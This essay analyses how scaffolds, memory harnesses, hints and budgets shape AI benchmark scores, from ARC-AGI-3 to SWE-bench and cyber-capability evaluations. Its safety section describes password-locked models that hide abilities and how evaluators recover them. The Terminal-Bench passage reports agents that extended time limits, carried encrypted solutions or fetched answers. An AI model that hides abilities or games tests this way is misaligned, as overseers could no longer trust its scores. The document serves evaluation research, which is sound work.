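| "The first level teaches the controls, and later levels combine earlier ideas." | Knowledge of ARC-AGI-3 in general |
| "The blue block copies your last three moves." | The rules of one game |

The second line doesn't give the rules of any game, and a person could guess it after playing a few levels. But it is true of every ARC-AGI-3 game by design, so it saves the model some exploration in each one. The launch rule excluded even this line.

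ARC Prize also published a scaffold that replays human moves. According to the paper, it scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for scaffolded entries, includes what seems to be the same idea under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", with a score of 95.3%. If replaying recorded moves can score this well, a high public score alone is not evidence that the model worked anything out.

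With no scaffold, the best models scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model would score 0.5% by clearing only the first level, at human speed, in about four of 55 five-level games.

The rule had a gap, because a company could still run any tools behind its own API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. ARC Prize added nothing on its side, but it couldn't see the company's tools and counted them as part of the model. A program that was a forbidden scaffold when an outsider wrote it could therefore count as part of the model when the model's maker wrote it. ARC Prize expected good ideas to move from scaffolds into models, and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

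### Symbolica's 36% on the first day

On launch day, the company Symbolica reported a score of 36.08% on the public games with Opus 4.6. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the system passed 113 of 182 levels and completed seven of the 25 games, for $1,005. Symbolica compared this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, for $8,900. That baseline appears to be an official score on the semi-private games, but the difference between the public and semi-private sets is far too small to explain the gap.

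Symbolica's scaffold has one main agent that assigns tasks to other agents and never plays itself. The other agents play and send back short written reports. This keeps the main agent's context, the text it can read at one time, from filling up with grids.

The dispute was over what else the scaffold contained. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, lairv passed on the developers' claim that the scaffold wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former developer of Symbolica's software answered that the underlying toolkit was general, but that any application needs its own interface and instructions for using it. The aim, the developer wrote, was to see how the agent would do "short of telling the agent any solutions".

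These positions are compatible. Someone can use a general toolkit to build a scaffold for one benchmark. The launch rule excluded prompts written for ARC-AGI-3 even if they revealed no solutions, so Chollet was right about the rule. But some critics went further and said the prompts had effectively solved the games for the model, and Symbolica's scores for individual games suggest otherwise.

Only three of the 25 games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, had been available before the launch. If Symbolica had written its prompts around known games, it should have done much better on those three, but it averaged 34% on them and 36% on the other 22. Three games are a small sample, and their scores ranged from 7% to 78%. Still, the scaffold seems to have been prepared for a type of game, with little help on particular games.

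A commenter in the same thread, krackers, called the ban on scaffolds arbitrary, because any tool use needs one and the paper never says exactly which are valid. The ban makes sense for ARC Prize's purpose, but krackers was right that the boundary was unclear. Some program has to show the model each frame, decide how much history to include and send the model's move to the game. ARC Prize's own setup, which it called "no harness", did all of this too, and OpenAI later complained about the choices ARC Prize had made.

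### The Duke result

ARC Prize's main evidence against scaffolds came from a test with outside researchers, who built scaffolds with access to only three public games. ARC Prize then ran the scaffolds on the full public set. One scaffold, from a team at Duke University, kept a log of the game and let the model search the log with Python, for example to find every time it had pressed a certain key.

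On a version of a game called tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with the Duke scaffold. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents results like these as clear evidence that a scaffold's success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported these results as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

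According to the paper, though, the three games the researchers had to work with were ls20, ft09 and vc33, not tr87. If that list is complete, both games were new to the Duke team, whose scaffold worked on one and failed on the other.

The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Duke scaffold at 50.2% on the whole public set. Even with perfect scores on all three development games, the scaffold would have to average about 43% on the other 22 to reach that total. The figure is self-reported, but if it is right, the scaffold transferred rather well to new games in the same format.

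ARC Prize's argument is stronger on its other point, that success on these games needn't carry over to different tasks. A scaffold designed for logs of coloured grids may not help a model book travel, for example, and the Duke test didn't measure transfer to other tasks. With the scaffold, Opus 4.6 nearly matched human efficiency on tr87, which shows that it could play through ARC Prize's interface. Its 0% on that game without the scaffold therefore wasn't due to an inability to read the grid.

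### Models that write their own copy of the game

By July, several entries on the community leaderboard had reached nearly 100% on the public games. Tycho scored 100%, Retrodict 99.9% and baseline1 99.0%. The details vary, but baseline1 shows the usual method:

1. The model plays and records what happens.
2. It writes a Python program that predicts how the grid changes after each action.
3. The scaffold compares the program's predictions with the recording, and the model fixes any mistakes.
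4. The model uses the program to plan, then plays the plan in the real game.

Greenblatt's script likewise tested programs against known examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to collect the examples itself, and every move it makes to do so counts against its score.

Some critics thought it was cheating to plan on a copy of the game, because the benchmark should test whether a model can picture the game for itself. The model still has to discover the rules before it can program them, since the method doesn't supply them. But the method does help with strategy. ARC Prize lists modelling and planning among the four abilities the benchmark tests, and a scaffold like this instructs the model to do both and gives it a reliable way to check its work.

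How much the scaffold helps depends on the model. An earlier run of baseline1 scored 41% with GPT-5.4 and completed eight games, while GPT-5.5 scored 58% and completed 15. With ARC Prize's own setup, both models scored below 1% on the semi-private games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models was therefore much larger with the scaffold than in the official test.

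Another such scaffold, Schema, drew much discussion that summer. Its announcement, which the Hacker News user westurner quotes, reports 99% on the public set with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are self-reported. To get the first, Schema ran Opus 4.8 on every game, then reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher result. It got the second the same way, using two reasoning settings of GPT-5.6 Sol.

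Using a cheap model first is a sensible way to save money, but here the games to replay were chosen using the official score, which a player on a hidden game doesn't see. The MIT exam study had the same problem, because it used the grader's marks to choose which questions to try again. Schema's first-round scores would be a fairer measure of what it can do on a new game.

### What "general" covers

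The community leaderboard accepts only "general purpose" entries, but these differ widely. In May, ARC Prize itself adapted OpenClaw, a general agent program, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. It scored 5.2% on the public games at a cost of $2,912, so tools alone were evidently not enough for a high score.

*Continual Harness* is general in a stricter sense. It lets the model write its own notes and reusable skills, and change its prompt, while it plays. Karten reports that it had already played through early parts of two Pokémon games without hand-made tools or knowledge of the games. It scored 20.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. NVIDIA adapted AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors, to ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Its scaffold kept the history in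 an outside log and checked the model's plans before carrying them out, and the model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

We can't rank the scaffolds by these scores, because the models differed and improved quickly between May and August. The scores do show that a strong model can get a nearly perfect score on the public set without a scaffold that contains the rules of any game. But as with Gambonanza, a designer can try many general prompts on the public games and keep the best one.

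Supplying the rules directly changes what the score measures. Bedi (2026) had an agent using GPT-5.6 play the public games and write manuals for them. Given those manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, scored 96.42% on the same games. This usefully demonstrates that one model can teach another, which is how Bedi presents it. Gemini's score, however, measures how well it follows a manual.

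### Testing scaffolds on hidden games

ARC Prize could settle much of this by running each finished scaffold on games the scaffold's designer has never seen. Its competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, does this with smaller models. ARC Prize (2026) announced the first milestone winners after the June deadline.

First place went to The Duck, by the company Tufa Labs. It runs a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and has it write and run Python as it plays, much like the Duke scaffold. When the conversation gets too long, it drops the oldest messages but keeps the instructions and recent history. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several candidate moves and have a separate step choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. Forge's developer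 also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

This is good evidence that a general code-writing scaffold can carry over to unseen games, and that more elaborate help may not. It is weaker evidence about the near-perfect public scores, because those came from much stronger models. The right test would be to run the same scaffolds, unchanged, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize now does something similar for community entries it chooses to verify, and accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 percentage points of each other.

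### Can a neutral scaffold hold a model back?

Official scores rose sharply in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

OpenAI thought the score of its model, Sol, was suspiciously low. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders trace much of the problem to ARC Prize's supposedly neutral setup. Sol reasons privately before it answers, and the setup deleted this reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

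It also lost the moves themselves, because the setup discarded the oldest part of the conversation once the total passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit. In Symbolica's four highest-scoring games, the agent took between 118 and 516 actions. In games of that length, the official setup would have discarded the early levels long before the end, although later levels build on them.

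Behaviour that looks like poor reasoning could be partly due to this forgetting. When Opus 4.8 reached the fourth level of a game called dc22, it spent about 490 actions switching between five contradictory theories and repeating the same clicks. A person who could remember only the last few dozen frames might do the same. But we can't tell from the replay alone whether memory or reasoning caused this behaviour.

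OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, replaced old parts of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

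The settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, as OpenAI's title says. The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. News reports mixed up the two kinds of score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's public score of 38.3% with Opus 5's semi-private score of 30.2%. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it shows why the reported scores don't establish that Sol beat Opus 5.

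According to The Decoder, people also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had put OpenAI at a disadvantage by using an older type of interface for its models, one that lacked features Anthropic's already had. A uniform setup can unintentionally favour one company, because companies train their models to manage memory in different ways. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and that its products work this way too. Deleting that reasoning therefore tests Sol under conditions it wasn't trained for and that most users would never encounter.

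Chollet largely accepted this. He said that scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format were still not allowed, but that general settings were fair if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but he would accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

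At launch, ARC Prize wanted every model to take the official test under identical conditions. Chollet's new distinction depended instead on why a feature existed. A memory system built for all customers would be acceptable, but the same system built for ARC-AGI-3 would not. This seems a better rule, because a general memory system gives the model no information about the games, and human testers could remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

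A rule about scaffolds can't detect preparation done in training, though. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. This is speculation, as Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, while its lead on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger. Such training would be the general preparation that the launch rule tried to exclude, but inspecting prompts wouldn't reveal it because its effects would be in the weights.

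### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

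| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the Standard harness, Astra did much better when it could reason for longer each turn, but longer reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter. One would expect this if Astra spent much of its effort in the Standard test reconstructing what it had already worked out. The better results with the adapter also cost less, so a bigger budget can't explain them.

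TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than its best Standard result. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that run probably came from how the adapter kept and summarised the rest of the conversation.

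Neither harness contained game rules, strategy advice or extra tools, so the 37-point gap between the best scores looks like an effect of memory. The Standard score still measures how well Astra can play when it has to decide what to write down, and taking good notes is a real ability. A person who could keep only written notes between moves would also do worse. But ARC Prize's stated purpose is to compare models with people, and the adapter comes closer to the conditions of the human test because the testers could remember their earlier moves.

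A disadvantage of the adapter is that the reasoning it preserves is "opaque", meaning that outsiders can't read it. ARC Prize can see every move but can't fully check what information the model's private state carries from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, by contrast, the notes are text that anyone can inspect.

Astra had two scores, and many reports, including one from TNW, compared the higher one, 99.9%, with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later corrected this because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, the score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a large jump, and the change of adapter can't explain most of it.

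But the same article makes a similar mistake. It says an NVIDIA scaffold took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, without mentioning that the 30.2% is from the semi-private set and the NVIDIA result is from the public set.

### Memory, tools, strategy and game knowledge

The scores are easier to interpret alongside what each setup supplied:

| Setup and model | Memory | Tools | Strategy or knowledge supplied | Score | Games |
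|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch test, Opus 4.6 | Its own earlier replies | None | None | 0.50% | Semi-private |
| Symbolica, Opus 4.6 | Short reports from other agents | Custom interface to the games | Prompts written for ARC-AGI-3 | 36.08% | Public |
| Duke scaffold | Searchable log | Text search and Python | A way of studying past moves | 50.2% | Public |
| Schema, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Record of the game | Code | A method for copying and testing the game | 99% | Public |
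| Strands Agents, Opus 5 | Outside log | Scripts | A cycle of planning and checking | 99.95% | Public |
| OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier reasoning and summaries | None | None | 38.3% | Public |
| Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra | Notes the model chose to keep | None | None | 62.7% | Semi-private |
| Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra | Earlier reasoning and summaries | None | None | 99.9% | Semi-private |

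Chollet's distinction is easy to apply to Symbolica's prompts and OpenAI's settings, but harder to apply to code execution. Many developers let a model run the code it writes, and this practice was not invented for ARC-AGI-3, so by the reasoning that allowed compaction, a general code tool could also be fair. ARC Prize nevertheless keeps tools off by default and says it will declare any exception. One defence of this policy is that the human testers had no external tools either. They had to picture the next few moves in their heads, while a model with Python can search through thousands of moves exactly.

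Astra's result makes this less pressing for the strongest models. ARC Prize observed that Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan. Schema and baseline1 had instructed earlier models to do this, but Astra did it without instructions from any scaffold. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that useful methods would move from scaffolds into models, and this seems to have happened within about six months, at least for this benchmark.

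### The position in December 2026

The *Official Testing Policy* now allows both harnesses on the official leaderboard, with each result labeled by harness. The Standard harness keeps conditions identical for every model, while the Provider Adapter allows each company's general memory features. Scaffolds made for the benchmark still belong on the community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported and come from the public games.

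The policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all the Astra runs in the table above cost more than that. ARC Prize has also promised clear labels, but the summary in its *Results* still gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is evidently the adapter result. By 20 November, it also listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

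The leading models score so high that a better scaffold can hardly improve their results, but the choice of harness could still matter a lot for other models. The same list has Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, and a reader can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap is due to memory.

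## Safety evaluations: planted abilities, guided tasks and large token budgets

ARC Prize withheld tools and advice because it wanted to know what a model could do alone. Safety evaluators usually want to know what a determined person could get a model to do, such as break into a computer system, so they have a reason to give the model any help that person might give it. If they give too little, they may tell a company that a dangerous model is safe to release.

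Safety evaluations still need some limit on prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the ability itself. In their example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't.

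Evaluators have often given models too little help. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, recount that Meta's tests of hacking ability found success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software flaw. Google's Project Zero then raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another test, an early evaluation reported at most 40%, and a later team reached 92% after five weeks of work.

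The opposite error is to mistake the evaluator's skill for a dangerous ability in the model. Suppose a security expert finds the weak point in a system, tells the model where it is and explains how to exploit it, and the model then types the commands. This shows little added danger, because an expert who can write that prompt hardly needs the model and a beginner couldn't have written it. A false alarm may delay a useful model, but it is usually less harmful than missing a real danger, because a company can test again before release but can't undo misuse afterward.

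It also matters whether the expert would have to repeat the work. Building a good general scaffold takes skill, but once somebody publishes it, any beginner can download it. Evaluators are therefore right to include it. Finding the weak point in one system helps only with that system, so the expert would have to repeat the search for each new one.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

With an ordinary model, evaluators can't tell whether they have found everything it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. For computer programming, the experiment went like this:

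1. They trained a copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder, a fairly small programming model, on GPT-4's solutions to make it as good as possible.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to imitate the improved copy, which it did badly.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the Deepseek model on both sets of answers. Problems with the password came with the good answers, and problems without it came with the bad ones.
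4. They retrained this "locked" model on a few good solutions to problems without the password.
5. They tested it on new problems, again without the password.

The locked model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

Retraining on a single solved problem was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming, maths and explaining mistakes in code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred solved examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. This helps safety testing because evaluators may not have good examples of the exact ability they are worried about.

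Prompts did much worse. Worked examples in the prompt didn't raise the locked model's accuracy, and neither did some simple tricks for getting around a model's training. Only prompts with something very close to the real password helped. A prompt contest on one of these models would probably have ended without a winner, even though the model had the ability. This strongly supports Branwen's rule that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge.

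Retraining can also teach a model new abilities, so a higher score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the ability was hidden. But a single solved problem can hardly teach a model mathematics. In another version of the experiment, the solutions used for retraining came from Llama 7B, a weaker model than the locked one. The locked model became more accurate than Llama 7B, and the solutions can't easily explain the extra accuracy. It still scored lower than it did with the password, so an evaluator who has only mediocre examples may underestimate a model.

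A control model that never had the ability gives a more direct test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred solved problems raise a locked model from 10% to 45% and a similar control model from 10% to 15%. Teaching could then explain about five points of the locked model's rise, and the other 30 would be elicitation. If the control also reached 45%, teaching could explain the whole rise. The two models need to be otherwise alike, because a smaller control might learn more slowly.

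The same comparison works for prompts. A dictionary would help a model that knows no French, while a request to imitate a translator would help only a model that already knows some. Miconi applied the same idea by using an invented arithmetic operation, which no model could have known beforehand.

Sometimes evaluators have no good solutions to train a model on but can recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, kept the best 64, trained the model on them and repeated this 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden programming ability when the initial visible answers were good enough. In maths, the model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct answers to learn from. This could be a serious problem for evaluators testing abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody can write the examples and the model may rarely produce a good answer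 by chance.

Naturally hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than planted ones. In a small experiment with invented functions, models that had a password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that got one later. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their method makes the good behaviour unusually prominent inside the model, which could make it easier to recover.

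### Reporting scores with and without guidance

Evaluators can report results at several levels of help. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) did this with 40 tasks from professional-level "capture the flag" contests. Players in these contests prove they have solved a task by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag.

In unguided mode, the model gets the task and its files. In guided mode, it first answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag. One question in the published example asks which file contains a weakness, and the next question names the file. GPT-4o got the first of these wrong but still found the flag.

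Cybench reports three scores. The unguided and guided scores both count only whether the model found the flag, so readers can compare them. The third is the share of the questions that the model answered correctly. These are the results for one attempt per task:

| Model | Flags found, unguided | Flags found, guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
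| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Guidance helped surprisingly little. Across all eight models, it raised the number of flags from 31 to 35 out of 320 attempts, and three models did worse with it. Chance could explain much of this. Models also had 15 steps for a whole unguided task but five for each question in a guided one, so a guided model could run out of steps on the hard part despite having more in total.

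Guidance did help with some harder tasks. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With it, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. The hardest task had taken nearly 25 hours. No model could solve it even when the questions named the type of attack, just as pasting in the algorithm wasn't enough in Apple's tests.

The question score is useful for measuring progress but easy to misread. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest question score, 46.8%, but found only four of the 40 flags. Someone who saw only the question score might think it could complete nearly half of the break-ins.

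A safety evaluator can use these labels to consider what different users could get from the model. The unguided score is closer to what a beginner would get, and the guided score is closer to what someone who already knew roughly where to look would get. But neither score was an upper limit for these models. The agent kept only its last three steps in memory, and most models could write at most 2,000 tokens at a time, so the set-up may have limited their performance, as ARC Prize's did later.

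Evaluators also need to state how they combine repeated runs. In a further test of four scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues gave models three attempts at each task and counted the best. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which used 39 Cybench tasks, instead averaged three separate runs. Counting the best of three gives a higher figure, which is often more relevant to safety because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

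### Hints, hidden tests and unfair names

Software benchmarks have needed similar but more detailed rules, partly because companies compete over the scores. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report and the program's code from before the repair. The model must write a repair, which is then checked with tests the model hasn't seen.

Anyone can download the answers to SWE-bench. Its data description lists the tests and the official repair, the latter with the note "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". The data have also included a hints field containing people's comments on the original report. A programmer would naturally read these comments, but they can describe the repair.

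The leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, accepted only results from a single attempt without the hints. Aider (2024) explained this rule when it reported a record score of 26.3% for its coding tool. Eight days later, it corrected its comparison chart so that the rival scores also came from single attempts without hints. Even without the hints, every entrant is allowed to read the problem reports, some of which describe the solution.

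These rules depend heavily on trust. In November, the SWE-bench team (2025) compared submitted repairs with the official ones to check for copying. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, an average of 6.7% of repairs contained the official changes word for word, ignoring comments. A few matches are normal, since a small repair may have only one obvious form. The team decided to question any future entry in which more than 20% of repairs match.

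One entry, Honeycomb, had a match rate of 78.7%. Its file contained repairs for 2,236 tasks, though the leaderboard had correctly scored only the relevant 500. Among those 500, the match rate was an ordinary 3.2%. The team concluded that someone had probably uploaded the official repairs for the other tasks by mistake, so the check found an error but no evidence of cheating. The check would miss an entrant who copied a repair and reworded it.

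Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes clearer violations on its own leaderboard:

| What the entry did | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenBlock's agent changed the time limits | OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was cheating, and resubmitted |
| The same agent contained encrypted solutions | Terminal-Bench removed it, and OpenBlock apologised |
| QuantFlow's agent uploaded the tests with its other files | Terminal-Bench removed it and invited QuantFlow, which called this an accident, to resubmit |
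| ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet into its own instructions | Terminal-Bench rescored the affected attempts |

Terminal-Bench lists both stored solutions and extra time as cheating, though they are very different kinds of help. Counting extra time as cheating is reasonable for a leaderboard, since everyone else worked within the limits and Lambert's figures show that more time can raise a score by many points. A safety evaluator would probably also want to test with longer time limits and report that result separately, but stored solutions would be useless for both leaderboards and safety evaluations.

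Too little information can also make a test unfair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. A model could write a good repair but fail because it chose another name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* addresses a related problem by telling the model not to modify the tests, since it might otherwise rename something throughout the program, including in its own copy of the tests, and then fail the original ones.

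Newer benchmarks therefore add hints taken from the official solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes that these hints give only the new names that the repair and the tests both use, where each belongs and how to call it. For a function that detects a computer's language settings, this hint gives the function's name, file and inputs. A fuller hint, thirteen times as long, also includes the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to report.

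On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the proposed rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with these hints. With broader rules, which revealed between 4.8 and 17.2 names per task, it solved between 92 and 95. Most of the extra names evidently weren't needed, and the small difference could be luck because the model ran only once per task.

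This is a sensible minimum for names, but a test can also unfairly require other things, such as the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. Telling the model about such a requirement is closer to stating the task rules than to helping it program.

SWE-bench also uses separate leaderboards for different kinds of scaffolds. Its main leaderboard accepts complex systems, including ones that make several attempts and review them, while SWE-bench Bash Only runs every model in the same very simple agent. ARC Prize later similarly separated its official and community leaderboards.

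### A hacking contest as a measuring tool

A benchmark's own scaffold may be poor, so evaluators can also invite outsiders to build better ones. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research organised AI entries in two hacking contests that were also open to people, and offered $7,500 in prizes.

The first contest had 20 tasks and lasted 48 hours. Six AI teams entered seven agents, which had to work without human help. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one task. Teams with the same number of solutions were ranked by speed.

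| Agent | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20th |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 | 21st |
| FCT | 19 | 30th |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33rd |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34th |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65th |
| Palisade's React&Plan agent | 14 | 66th |

Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th with 19 tasks solved, which matches FCT, an entry that Palisade lists under the major AI companies.

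The best agent was in the top 5% of all registered teams, or the top 13% of those that solved anything. The second figure is more meaningful because many registered teams may never have seriously tried. Still, most of the agents beat most of the people. Some of the fastest human teams kept up with the agents, which their members attributed to years of practice with the standard methods.

Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own React&Plan agent would solve about half the tasks. The contest showed that AI could solve considerably more. But Palisade's other entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for this kind of contest, also solved 19, so one team could have discovered this by trying another tool.

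CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while the person behind Imperturbable spent 17. Much of that time went into prompts, which told the model to inspect each task carefully, not to guess the flag from its likely meaning, and to use suitable tools. This general advice was apparently enough for tasks at this level. The contest was too easy to show what CAI's extra development time had achieved.

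A harder contest later that month gave better evidence for inviting outsiders. CAI solved 20 of 62 tasks and came 859th of 8,129 registered teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Palisade explains that its software wasn't designed to communicate with other machines, which about two thirds of the tasks required. An evaluation using only Palisade's agents would have badly underestimated what AI could do, mainly because of that software rather than the models.

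But the open format attracted few people. Palisade had invited nine companies that build AI for security testing, and none accepted, though CAI's developers volunteered without an invitation. In the second contest, CAI was the only agent from outside Palisade. With so few entrants, a weak result wouldn't have been good evidence that AI couldn't do the tasks. The prize money was also only part of the cost. At $50 an hour, CAI's 500 hours alone would have cost $25,000, more than three times the total prize money.

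### How much should a model be allowed to spend?

An agent can often do better by working longer or trying again. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that its coding agent solved 60.6% of tasks with one attempt, and 66.4% when a second model chose the best of five attempts. The score rose by about 2.5 percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. At that rate, another ten points would take 80 attempts per task.

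The second model chose without seeing the hidden tests, so 66.4% is a fair score for the whole system, as long as readers know that it took five attempts.

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. Epoch AI reminds models after each step how many tokens they have left. An agent may still decide it has finished long before its tokens run out, and its score will then seem to have reached a limit.

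Researchers studied this problem in June 2026 with a writing task. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge liked. It could get the judge's scores for a fixed budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 poems. As the budget grew, Opus requested more scores but used a smaller share of it.

The researchers then told Opus in a general prompt that a nearly perfect score was possible, and advised it to test very different ideas, compare them carefully and keep improving. They also added a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh one whenever it tried to finish, and gave the new agent a summary and the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the score at every budget.

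The most useful part of the prompt seems to have been the statement that success was possible. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 only that statement, its score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on a scale adjusted for the judges' difficulty. The statement is a hint in the sense that it gives the model a fact about the task that it would otherwise have to discover. But it contains no method, and a user could write it without knowing whether it was true. It is therefore fair help in a safety evaluation, because an attacker could also tell a model that a system has a weakness, without any downside.

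Ordering the agent to continue worked badly. In 13 of 15 such runs with the largest budget, Opus wrote that it had run out of useful ideas or couldn't improve further, and then stopped buying scores. On average, these runs had more than half the budget left. When the scaffold instead required the agent to spend 95% of its budget, the agent wasted much of the money scoring old ideas again. Starting a fresh agent worked better, probably because a shorter record of past work left it freer to explore.

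"Every budget" here refers to the number of scores from the judge. The helped agents also wrote more. With 1,000 scores, the versions that regularly shortened or restarted the conversation used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the version with only the prompt, so they would look less impressive on a chart of score against total tokens. The experiment covered one narrow kind of task, and the same methods may not double scores elsewhere.

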